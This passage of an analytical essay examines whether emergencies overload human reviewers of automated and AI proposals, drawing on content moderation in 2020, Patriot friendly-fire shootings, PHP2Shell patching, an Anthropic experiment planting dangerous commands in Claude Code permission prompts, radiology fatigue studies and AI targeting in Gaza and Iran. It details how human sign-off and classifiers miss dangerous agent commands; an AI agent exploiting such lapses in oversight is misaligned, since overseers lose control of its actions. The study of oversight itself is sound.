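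Mohan attributed the decision to the volume of uploads, but volume alone may not explain it. At one upload a second, 60 moderators could just keep pace if each review took a minute, and YouTube's parent company Google had already announced plans to have up to 10,000 moderators across its services. The comparison is rough, because the software may have flagged many more videos than the genuine copies, and few moderators may have been on duty for this queue. The PBS reporter instead emphasized that the humans were too slow. A copy remained visible while it waited for review, so others could watch it and copy it again. Even a team large enough to clear the queue would have left each video online for the minutes that a review took.

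In this case, managers took the decision away from the reviewers. This differs from premise 4, under which the reviewers would have started approving removals without looking. It was also reasonable for the company to risk removing news reports by mistake, because a report can be restored a day later with limited harm, while nobody can undo the viewing of a massacre.

### Moderators sent home, 2020

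A year later, in March 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic left the same companies short of reviewers. Facebook sent its content reviewers home, and YouTube began to rely more on software so that its reviewers could stay away from the office. The reviewers' absence was the main cause of the shortage, which would have happened even without a rise in posts.

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes the choice the company faced. It could limit removals to what its remaining reviewers could handle, which would keep removals accurate but leave more harmful videos online. It chose instead to let the software remove more videos without review, accepting that some of them would have broken no rules. The company added that in an ordinary quarter its reviewers clear millions of videos that the software has flagged, so human review had been preventing many wrongful removals.

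Neowin (2020) reported that YouTube removed 11,401,696 videos from April to June 2020. This was roughly double the previous quarter's total but only 27% more than in the same months of 2019. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* give figures for appeals. The figures for Facebook and its subsidiary Instagram come from Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide*, and from the digital-rights group EFF.

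| 2020 | January–March | April–June | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube: removals for violent extremism | about 260,000 | 921,000 | TheWrap |
| YouTube: appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 | TheWrap |
| YouTube: videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 | The Independent |
| Facebook: action on hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | Rosen |
| Facebook: action on suicide and self-injury | 1.7 million | 911,000 | Gizmodo |
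| Instagram: removals for child nudity and exploitation | about 1 million | about 500,000 | EFF |

The share of YouTube appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. This does not mean that half of all removals were wrong, because uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals, and those with a good case were probably more likely to appeal. The 161,000 reinstated videos amount to 1.4% of all removals. The true error rate is higher, since many people whose videos were removed by mistake will not have appealed, but these figures do not allow a much more precise estimate.

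YouTube softened the effect of these errors. It mostly stopped issuing strikes, which can lead to a user losing their channel, for videos that no person had reviewed, and it assigned extra staff to appeals. Human review thus moved from before the removal to after it, or in Baum and Laux's terms, from a gate to later correction. Later correction works for removals because YouTube can restore a video.

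Facebook's response varied with the content. Removals of hate speech, which its software handled well, rose sharply, though Rosen attributes this to better detection in several languages and not simply to the absence of people. Facebook relied heavily on people to review content involving suicide and child exploitation, so it acted on fewer of these posts and gave priority to the worst. Much of the rest presumably stayed up. The pandemic cannot explain the whole decline, however. According to Gizmodo, Facebook had acted on 5 million pieces of suicide and self-injury content in the last quarter of 2019, so most of the decline came in the next quarter, when its reviewers were at work until March.

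Facebook also lost some of its ability to find its own mistakes. It could not always offer appeals, and EFF notes that Instagram recorded none from April to June. Instagram removed more than 380,000 posts as terrorist content that quarter and restored 70, compared with about 440,000 removed and 690 restored the quarter before. Restorations more likely fell because users had no way to object than because removals became more accurate. On Facebook, where the company still reviewed many complaints, the share of such posts that it restored rose from 3.2% to 6.1%. Rosen adds that the company could not calculate how common violent and graphic content was on Facebook that quarter. An organisation short of reviewers may give up measurement early, and then it has no catch rate from which to judge the effect of the shortage.

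### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries fired on two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members, two of them in a British Tornado. The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so its operators believed they were the target. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

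Official reviews assigned blame differently. US Central Command's investigation, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), attributed the misidentification to a fault in the aircraft's transponder, the device that should have identified it as friendly. It found no negligence by the battery's crew, who had followed procedure. Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the Royal Air Force's inquiry had found several contributory factors and no single cause. FlightGlobal (2004) lists some besides the transponder: the computer's criteria for classifying targets, the rules for firing, and the crew's doctrine and training. The battery was also operating in what the military calls autonomous mode because it lacked communications equipment, meaning that it was cut off from the wider network, not that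 the computer fired by itself. The crew therefore lacked context that might have raised a doubt.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance across the whole war. It too criticised the identification equipment, which was already known to perform poorly in training exercises, and the weak links between batteries and other air defence systems. It also noted that the Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software. The board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design, but thought it suited this war poorly. In 30 days the batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

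When real targets are so rare, even a very accurate classifier produces a high proportion of false ones. Suppose it mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 sorties, it would raise about four false targets alongside the nine real ones, and a crew that trusted every classification would be wrong about nearly a third of them. In a war with 900 missiles and the same number of sorties, those four mistakes would be less than half a percent of the targets. Trusting the software was therefore dangerous in the war the crews fought, though it makes some sense under the heavy attack its designers had planned for.

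The Patriot shootings therefore support premise 2 but not premise 1. The crew were short of time because they appeared to face a physical deadline, and few targets competed for their attention. They approved a wrong classification, but it is less clear that they were rubber-stamping. To examine the classification in a way that could have led them to reject it, they would have needed better information or permission to wait for it, and they had been trained to engage early. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training to support this. It also expected future wars to involve missiles and aircraft at the same time, in which case operators would have more decisions to make as well as more control over them.

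### PHP2Shell and the rush to patch

AI systems that search software for security flaws have created a more recent kind of emergency. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, released urgent fixes for two critical flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The Next Web wrote that month in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* that security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects statements made as the fixes came out, including advice to take websites offline until their administrators had installed the fixes.

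In this case the proposed action was a software update, and the reviewer was an administrator who would normally test it before applying it to a live site. The PHP team had scheduled the release for 14:00 UTC on 21 October. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reported that several security companies saw exploitation attempts before the release. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) traced the earliest to 17 October, with mass activity soon after the fixes appeared. Administrators therefore had no safe period for testing the update once it was available.

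Administrators also had little evidence for judging the update. Tsai quotes an exchange in which someone suggested that changing one setting might be enough protection. Gina Peter Banyard, a PHP core developer, replied that only patching would help and added, "I sadly know too much." Developers have good reason to keep the details of a flaw from attackers, but administrators then have to take the update on trust. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* that governments urged immediate patching while technology vendors were still checking their own products for the flaws.

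Administrators could install the update at once, in effect relying on the PHP team's review instead of their own, or close the site and wait. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, December 2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK) had found no reports of mass exploitation. Perhaps the danger was smaller than people feared, or the quick response prevented mass attacks. The same day, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described another serious flaw that would get no emergency fix, so even during this crisis somebody judged that one dangerous flaw could wait.

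Hurried approval can also do harm. In mid-November 2026, a series of outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), among others. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence of a common cause or a cyberattack. But the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA outage to patching flaws that AI had found. One official's explanation of one outage is weak evidence that rushed patching does widespread damage, though it is consistent with what one would expect if administrators install many updates with less testing than usual.

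PHP2Shell supports premise 2 better than premise 1. An enormous number of administrators had to make decisions because of the flaws, but each had perhaps only one or two to make, so the total doesn't show much about any one person's workload. Overload is more likely at a vendor with hundreds of products to check, or at an agency that has to install fixes for many different flaws in the same week. If AI keeps making flaws easier to find, the second situation should become more common.

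### Whether the volume is a design choice

A critic of premise 1 could object, with good reason, that a crisis produces events, but designers decide how many of them require a person's decision. Engineers chose which conditions would sound an alarm at Milford Haven. The IChemE Safety Centre advises plants to start by correcting "bad actors", the few alarms that go off frequently and unnecessarily, because this removes much of the load. In 2020, YouTube openly considered limiting its software to what its reviewers could handle. An organisation could likewise limit how fast an AI agent may submit proposals, whatever is happening outside.

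But a lower count does not make the underlying problem smaller. YouTube rejected the lower volume because more harmful videos would have stayed up. Stanton argues that strategies for reducing alarms deprive operators of information, and prefers defining and presenting alarms more carefully to blocking those that have already gone off. Lowering the count is also harder against an adversary. YouTube's engineers designed a way to settle all copies of the Christchurch video with one decision, and uploaders then tried to defeat it.

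The process industries give another reason for doubt. Engineers there have had published limits on alarm rates since 1999, and they can rehearse many plant failures in advance, which most users of AI agents can't do. Yet Human Factors 101 says the limits would still challenge many hazardous sites, and the IChemE Safety Centre wrote as late as 2021 that most alarm systems fail in a plant upset. Designers can control the number of alarms, but many evidently don't, and once an alarm flood begins it is too late to review hundreds of settings. Premise 1 therefore needs a condition. A crisis multiplies the proposals unless somebody has limited them beforehand and is willing to accept the consequences of what the limit leaves out.

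### Crises that reduce routine work

Some emergencies reduce the number of ordinary decisions. Hospitals postponed routine operations in 2020, so an AI system that schedules operations would have had fewer to propose. The Patriot crews had very few missiles to judge during a month of war. Premise 1 is therefore false for some decisions in some crises, but the argument needs it to be true only for the decisions that reach a particular team.

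Facebook's actions on suicide and self-injury content fell by almost half in the second quarter of 2020. Rosen attributes the drop to a shortage of reviewers, so it doesn't show that users posted less of this material and doesn't support the objection. The number of completed decisions can fall because demand drops or because a team cannot keep up. Testing premise 1 properly therefore requires the number of proposals that arrived.

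The workload can also rise while the number of proposals falls. Suppose our ten reviewers normally receive 80 routine proposals an hour and spend five minutes on each, which takes 400 of their 600 minutes. In a crisis, the routine proposals drop to 20 an hour, and 55 unfamiliar ones arrive that need ten minutes each. The total falls from 80 to 75, but the work now takes 650 minutes, so the backlog grows.

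The quieter parts of an organisation could lend people to the busier ones, which is probably the best argument against the claim that crises overload reviewers. How much this would help depends on how far their skills transfer. A moderator who usually handles spam might learn within an hour to recognise altered versions of a known video. A clerk whose scheduling queue has emptied could not take over the decision to fire a missile, and would need a lot of training before testing a server update.

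## What overloaded reviewers do

Premise 4 predicts that reviewers overloaded by a crisis will approve proposals rather than refuse them or let them wait. The emergencies described above are poor tests of this, because YouTube's managers took the decision away from their moderators, and the Patriot crews had few targets to judge but bad information about them. Measuring what reviewers miss requires knowing the right answers.

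### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026. In auto mode, an AI classifier decides whether to approve individual commands, instead of the user. The company hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned their approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, because only the text on the screen had changed.

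The testers refused it 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked the same commands 937 times, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and subtraction gives the remaining figures:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. On these numbers, adding human sign-off would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers stopped just six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

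Early in a session, testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they stopped about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fall is expected from premise 4, but the low starting rate is at least as striking. Five out of six testers approved an obviously dangerous command while they were still fairly fresh, so about 83% of the commands would have gone through even if nobody's attention had declined.

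Late in their sessions, the testers did only slightly better than someone who refused 3% of prompts at random, the share that ordinary Claude Code users refuse. The comparison is loose because those users were doing real work. The experiment gives catch rates for the testers and the classifier, but Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused or the classifier would have blocked.

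The 13.6% catch rate may not apply to human review in general. Anthropic wanted people to adopt the product it was testing, and both rates depend on which commands the researchers planted. A different selection might have narrowed the gap, though only a very different one could have closed it. Testers also lost nothing if they let an agent wreck a practice environment, and developers guarding their own code would probably be more careful. On the other hand, the testers knew that somebody was watching them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

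The fall from 17% to 5% may not be entirely due to fatigue. People who click through prompts quickly see more of them, so the testers who met the dangerous command after 50 prompts may have been the hasty ones. Suppose careful testers stop 25% of dangerous commands, hasty ones stop 2%, and nobody tires. The overall rate would still fall from 17% to 5% if careful people made up 65% of the testers who met the command early and 13% of those who met it late. That is a large shift, so selection probably does not explain the whole decline. To rule it out, the researchers would have to give everyone a session of the same length and choose at random when the dangerous command appeared.

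The experiment also measured repetition rather than crisis conditions. Testers saw more prompts because their sessions went on longer, and no emergency made the prompts arrive faster or set a deadline.

### Reviewing against the clock

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which people approved or denied an AI agent's commands under time pressure. The average player stopped about two-thirds of the threats, almost five times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. Only 7% of players approved everything. About 35% caught every threat, though many of them did so partly by blocking safe commands. About 21% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

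The players had two advantages over Anthropic's testers. They knew they were looking for threats, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats, whereas the testers saw one in a whole session. They also made only about ten decisions in each game. Wauters had no group that played without a clock, so the game cannot show how many threats people missed because of the hurry. It is still evidence against the idea that hurry alone makes people stop looking.

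How often harmful items appear may strongly affect how well reviewers catch them. In radiology, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the "prevalence effect". Stanton's alarm experiment found no such effect, but the share of targets varied much less within that experiment than it does between Wauters's game and Anthropic's experiment. If the effect holds for AI proposals, an agent that rarely does anything dangerous is harder to supervise, because its reviewers have little reason to expect the next command to be dangerous.

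### What happens to radiologists over a long session

Breast cancer screening is structured like sign-off. A radiologist reads a long series of mammograms, nearly all of them harmless, and biopsies and later diagnoses show which judgments were right. Clearing a woman is like approving a proposal, and calling her back for further tests is like refusing one. The catch rate is the share of cancers that the radiologist flags, which doctors call sensitivity. The comparison is imperfect because no AI proposes anything in the screening studies, but they cover millions of real decisions.

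One figure that AI researchers use comes from a small part of this literature. Cowley and Gale (1997), in *Time-of-day effects on mammographic film reading performance*, analysed a British scheme in which radiologists test themselves on a set of films. Performance fell after 70 or 80 minutes, but the time of day made no significant difference. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, give the fall in recall (the share of cancers caught) as 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. They used this decline to test a system that sends fewer cases to an expert who is getting tired. Their experts were simulated, so their results add no further evidence about human fatigue.

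A loss of 12 percentage points would be serious, but people reading a test set know that no patient depends on their answers. Two much larger studies covered ordinary practice. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 experts in England who read the mammograms of 1,069,566 women. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, examined 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in Norway. The English figures below compare the start of a session with the 200th case, and the Norwegian ones compare the 10th case with the 150th.

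| Study | Measure | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor-Phillips and colleagues | Average time per case | 74 seconds | 55 seconds |
| | Women flagged for further tests | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Backmann and colleagues | Median time per case | 35 seconds | 23 seconds |
| | False alarms | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| | Sensitivity | 88.6% | 85.9% |

In both countries, readers sped up and flagged fewer women as they went on. In England, the share of cancers they found did not change significantly. A run of suspicious cases at the start of each session did not explain the pattern, because the pattern also appeared when two readers worked through the same cases in opposite orders. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that these experts do not suffer the "vigilance decrement", a loss of detection over time that researchers first reported in wartime radar operators.

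The English and Norwegian results conflict less than they seem to. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues estimate that every five further cases multiply the odds of finding a cancer by 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, that compounds to an 8% fall in the odds, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. In Norway, detected cancers fell by 10% between the 10th case and the 200th, from 4.0 to 3.6 per 1,000 readings. The English data are consistent with no decline, but also with one as large as Norway's. Both effects look mild beside the test-set figure. Over the first hundred cases, Norwegian sensitivity fell by less than two percentage points, compared with 12 in the test set, though the Norwegian measure leaves out cancers that both of a woman's readers missed.

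As they read more cases, the Norwegian radiologists probably began to demand stronger evidence before calling a woman back. Their false alarms fell by 20% between the 10th case and the 150th, but their detected cancers fell by only about 8%. If they had simply cleared a fifth of their later cases unread, both would have fallen by about a fifth. In 2011, Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, in *The time course of cancer detection performance*, had already interpreted Cowley and Gale's result as a rising threshold of this kind. These studies therefore support the claim in premise 4 that reviewers approve more as they go on, but count against its claim that they approve without scrutiny.

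### Heavier loads and longer shifts

*Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) reviews several studies of conditions harder than a two-hour session at a self-chosen pace. Across 2.9 million examinations, radiologists made more major interpretation errors on longer shifts and when they had more work. Trainees who worked for more than ten hours at a stretch had major discrepancies in 2% of their reports from the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier on. Twelve radiologists who read bone X-rays scored 0.926 for accuracy during the day and 0.806 after a night shift.

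Other comparisons in the same review found little or no loss. After a day's work, trainees' accuracy at finding nodules in chest scans fell from 79% to 75%, but fully qualified radiologists' accuracy did not fall. Radiologists who had worked for eight hours were as good at finding major fractures as a rested group. The link between volume and error may also have other causes, since cases on a busy shift can be harder as well as more numerous.

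Test-set experiments suggest that the type of image matters too. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* brought several of them together. In Backmann and colleagues' summary, readers caught less and raised fewer false alarms as they worked through 60 bone X-rays or 100 chest images, but not over 27 to 50 mammograms. In *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI*, overall accuracy tended to worsen when people read more than 50 scans in a batch. Researchers have suggested batches of 60 to 70 for mammograms, and the number may be lower for MRI because each scan contains more images to check. Proposals that are complicated to read may likewise tire reviewers sooner than simple ones.

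Pace is probably the most important difference between these studies and a surge. The mammogram readers could spend longer on a difficult image and take a break when they wanted one, but reviewers facing a growing queue may not be able to do either. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a test in which 22 airport baggage screeners looked for simulated threats in X-ray images. The screeners showed little sign of getting worse over time when the workload was low or moderate, but they did get worse when it was high.

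Tired reviewers sometimes drift towards refusal rather than approval. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop for 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy cases that readers correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. These readers raised more false alarms as the morning went on, the opposite of what happened in England and Norway. Overloaded reviewers who behaved like this would refuse many sound proposals. Mou and colleagues also found nine people whose accuracy at labelling everyday images dropped by more than ten percentage points between the two halves of a session. They selected these nine because of the drop, so the example shows that a large decline can happen in an easy task, but not how common it is.

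### Habit and fatigue

The usual explanation for careless approval is psychological. Reviewers tire and concentrate less well after sustained effort, and after a long series of harmless prompts they click "approve" out of habit. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. Habit could explain the increase, but so could better agents, new users or a different way of counting.

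Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they can evidently still say no. Plans appear less often than commands, so approving them has less chance to become routine. But people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different plan, so the gap between the rejection rates for plans and commands overstates how much more carefully people review plans.

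Breaks provide a better test. If time on task changes how people judge, a break should partly undo the change, and in the English data it did. Readers flagged about 5% of women at the start of a working day and 3.5% by the 200th case. After a break of at least 20 minutes, the rate rose to 4.7% and then declined again. This fits either recovery from fatigue or a habit that builds up during each session. It does not show that the break helped patients, because most of the extra flags were false alarms.

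### A rational reason to look less

Reviewers who are neither tired nor careless might still examine less when they are busy. Bartolucci and Vivo, whose queueing model appeared earlier, work out how long a reviewer should spend on each AI draft when every minute of review delays the rest of the queue. Let *π* be the probability, judged at a glance, that a draft contains an error. Let *K* be the cost if the error escapes, *κ* the effectiveness of review, and *θ* the cost of an hour of the reviewer's time. Reviewing for *r* hours reduces the chance that an error remains to *πe*^(−*κr*), so the expected cost is

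*Kπe*^(−*κr*) + *θr*.

At the very start of a review, the expected loss falls at a rate of *κKπ* an hour, while the reviewer's time costs *θ* an hour. Starting is worthwhile only if *κKπ* is greater than *θ*, which means that the risk has to exceed a threshold

*π\** = *θ* / (*κK*).

A draft below the threshold goes through unread. For a draft above it, the best review time is

*r\** = (1/*κ*) × ln(*π*/*π\**),

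where ln is the natural logarithm. At that point the remaining risk has fallen exactly to *π\**, and a further minute would cost more than it saves. Every draft that gets a review therefore leaves with the same remaining risk, and the share of errors caught at a given level of risk is 1 − *π\**/*π*.

In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, *κ* and *K* are both 2 and tasks arrive at 0.75 an hour. When most drafts look moderately risky, *θ* is 0.426 and the threshold is 0.426/4, or 0.106. They then make high-risk drafts more common and change nothing else. *θ* rises to 1.316 and the threshold to 0.329, so a reviewer who used to examine anything with more than about an 11% chance of error now examines only drafts with more than a 33% chance. The formulas give these results for three drafts:

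| Risk that the draft contains an error | Review time before | Errors caught before | Review time after | Errors caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 minutes | 47% | none | none |
| 50% | 46 minutes | 79% | 13 minutes | 34% |
| 80% | 60 minutes | 87% | 27 minutes | 59% |

*θ* triples because it comes from the queue itself. With the team's capacity set to one,

*θ* = *wλ*³*q* / [2(1 − *ρ*)²],

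where *w* is the cost of an hour's wait for one task, *λ* the arrival rate, *ρ* the utilisation and *q* the average of the squared human time per task. Riskier drafts need more review and more repairs, so *q* rises from 0.995 to 1.770, or 1.78 times. Utilisation goes from 50% to 62%, and because the spare capacity enters as a square, that multiplies *θ* by a further 1.74. The number of tasks has not changed, and by the standards of the earlier queueing calculations the team is still comfortable. Reviewers may therefore start to look less well before they are overloaded.

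The model is not based on measurements of reviewers, and two of its assumptions favour the crisis argument. It holds *K* fixed, whereas under the crisis argument errors do more harm in an emergency. If *K* and *θ* both tripled, the threshold would stay the same, apart from the effect of the extra load that more careful review would create. The threshold rises only if the reviewer's perceived loss from delay grows faster than their perceived loss from error. That may be common in an emergency, when managers notice a backlog within the hour but discover a bad approval weeks later. In Xiao's model of online doctors, haste also depends on who bears the loss.

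Bartolucci and Vivo also assume that a draft takes effect if nobody examines it. Their reviewers cannot refuse a draft unread, so the model cannot show that people would rather approve than refuse. It explains why busy reviewers examine less. Whether harmful proposals then take effect depends on the rule for unexamined ones.

Some Claude Code users seem to economise in this way. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. People make this choice before the first prompt appears, so fatigue from that day's prompts cannot explain it. They have apparently decided that the interruptions would be worse for them than the errors would be, though some may have reached that view after weeks of tiresome prompts.

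### Telling the two explanations apart

Anthropic's experiment fits both explanations. Habit would produce the decline over a session. But testers with nothing at stake had a *K* close to zero, which pushes the threshold above 1, so no command was worth reading, however dangerous it looked. Learning from experience could also produce the decline. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace puts the chance that the next prompt is harmful at 1/(*n* + 2) for somebody who has seen *n* harmless prompts and knows nothing else. After 50 prompts that is about 2%, well below either threshold in Bartolucci and Vivo's example. The text of the dangerous command would have corrected this estimate only for testers who read it.

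Backmann and colleagues estimate that shorter reading times account for just 17% of the decline in cancers detected by Norwegian radiologists. This is some evidence against a purely economic account, in which reviewers catch less only because they spend less time on each case. The estimate is observational, and the radiologists were not necessarily facing a long queue. Still, it suggests that slowing reviewers down would recover only part of what they miss.

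An experimenter could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time. Paying reviewers for each harmful proposal they stop would raise *K* and should restore the attention of those who were economising, but it would do less for those who were exhausted. A rest should help the exhausted reviewers but not those who were economising, unless the queue had shrunk in the meantime.

The remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is fatigue or habit, managers should shorten sessions, let people choose their breaks, and remove routine prompts so that the remaining ones stand out. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton suggest that if AI removed the straightforward normal cases, radiologists might catch a larger share of abnormalities because these would be less rare, though the harder caseload might also tire them more. If reviewers are making a rational choice to save time, managers need to make that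 time less scarce by adding staff, make review more effective with better evidence and tools, or change what reviewers stand to lose, for example by not blaming them for the backlog so that they can read more carefully.

Applying the wrong remedy could make matters worse. Suppose the ten reviewers from the earlier examples, who can examine 120 proposals an hour, each take a ten-minute break every hour. Their capacity drops to 100. They can still cope with 80 arrivals an hour, but at 108 the queue grows without limit, and reviewers who were already examining less to keep up would examine even less. Extra staff would do little for a developer who has been clicking "approve" by reflex on a quiet afternoon.

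### From calm conditions to emergencies

Most of these studies took place on ordinary days, and an emergency would change several things. Reviewers would lose control over their pace, and that control seems to have protected the mammogram readers. They might work through the night, and the proposals would be less familiar. All of this suggests that reviewers would make more errors than the studies found. But people in an emergency know that something is wrong, so they expect threats, like the players of Wauters's game. If harmful proposals become more common, the prevalence effect should also make them easier to catch. Real stakes should help as well, since neither the testers nor the players could do any damage.

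The 5% catch rate after 50 prompts is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in a crisis, which could be higher or lower. The direction of the change seems more certain for reviewers like Anthropic's testers, who approve a long run of brief technical prompts with little at stake. Their catch rate was already so low that a crisis could hardly lower it much further. For trained specialists who know what they are looking for and set their own pace, the evidence suggests that the catch rate falls slightly or not at all over a couple of hours. Nothing in it suggests that they would start rubber-stamping, although nobody in these studies faced anything like 600 proposals an hour.

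Premise 4 also includes the claim that reviewers approve proposals instead of letting them wait, which these studies hardly test. Researchers counted approvals and refusals, but not proposals left for later. In *Habituation at the Gate*, where code could wait, reviewers approved more and also took longer to get to each change. To find out which response is more common, an organisation could run a drill with planted errors, send some reviewers three times as many proposals as others, and record how many each group approves, refuses and leaves in the queue.

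## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

The Israeli and American militaries have both used AI systems to help choose targets, in Gaza after October 2023 and in Iran from February 2026. Both say that people check the targets. Nobody can undo an air strike, so a person's approval is the last chance to stop a mistake. The evidence about these approvals is much weaker than the evidence about human review of coding agents or mammograms. Neither military appears to have published how often its reviewers catch mistakes, and most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous officers and officials.

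### Lavender in Gaza

On 3 April 2024, according to Fortune (2024), the Israeli sister publications +972 and Local Call published an account of an AI system named Lavender. They had also shared the account with the Guardian. The journalist Yuval Abraham wrote it from unnamed sources, who said that Lavender marked people as suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It marked as many as 37,000 people, according to a Democracy Now! interview with Abraham.

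According to the sources summarised by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, and did not require them to check why the system had chosen somebody or to look at the raw intelligence. One source described the officers as often no more than a "rubber stamp", and reported normally spending about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

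An officer who makes that check can refuse a proposal only when the system has marked a woman. Ynet reports that the army approved extensive use of Lavender after an intelligence unit checked a random sample of its results and put its accuracy at 90%. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, the system marked 3,700 of them wrongly. If, to use an invented figure, one in twenty of those 3,700 was a woman and officers noticed every one, they would catch 5% of the errors and leave 3,515 wrongly marked men on the list. Any realistic figure gives a low catch rate, because the check cannot distinguish a fighter from a male civilian.

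The important human decision therefore came earlier, when commanders accepted the result of the sample. Baum and Laux would call this control in advance. A sample can show that about a tenth of the names are wrong, but not which ones. The people who approved each name should have found those errors.

The number of names alone does not explain a 20-second review. At that speed, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. At five minutes each, the reviews would take about 3,100 hours, which ten officers on duty around the clock could finish in 13 days. Properly examining the intelligence on one person may take far longer. At two hours each, 100 analysts working eight hours a day would need about three months. Fortune notes that the army had previously allowed such killings only after it had thoroughly assessed the target and determined that the target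 was a senior Hamas operative.

If a proper review took two hours, the army had to accept fewer or later strikes, find more analysts, or review less carefully. The sources describe pressure to review less carefully. "They were always pressuring us, to provide more targets," an intelligence officer said in the account that Ynet quotes. Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* describes the system's purpose as removing the "human bottleneck" in assessing intelligence. According to Democracy Now!, a second system tracked people on the list so that the military could strike them at home. This may have imposed a real deadline, since the person could leave home again. But analysts could have checked days earlier, before the tracking began, whether that person was a fighter.

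The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes the account. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described its information systems as tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target is lawful. In its reply to the Guardian, partly reproduced in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the IDF described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives eligible for attack. It also said that it directs strikes only at military targets and follows the rules on proportionality and precaution.

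These accounts conflict over what Lavender was and how officers used it, but both could be partly true, since an army can order independent checks and officers under pressure can skip them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the IDF's systems, but that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy. The 20-second figure should also be treated with caution, because it is one person's estimate of their own practice, not a measured average, and was made without any of the controls used in the experiments on permission prompts.

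### How the Maven Smart System works

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026. The main American targeting software was the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the steps from detecting a target to ordering a strike.

Maven combines intelligence on one map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models search satellite pictures and drone video and draw a yellow box around anything that may be a target. Analysts are responsible for checking these labels. A user can then select a target and compare the available aircraft or missiles by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm ranks the options. The user orders the strike from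 the same screen and watches the result. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

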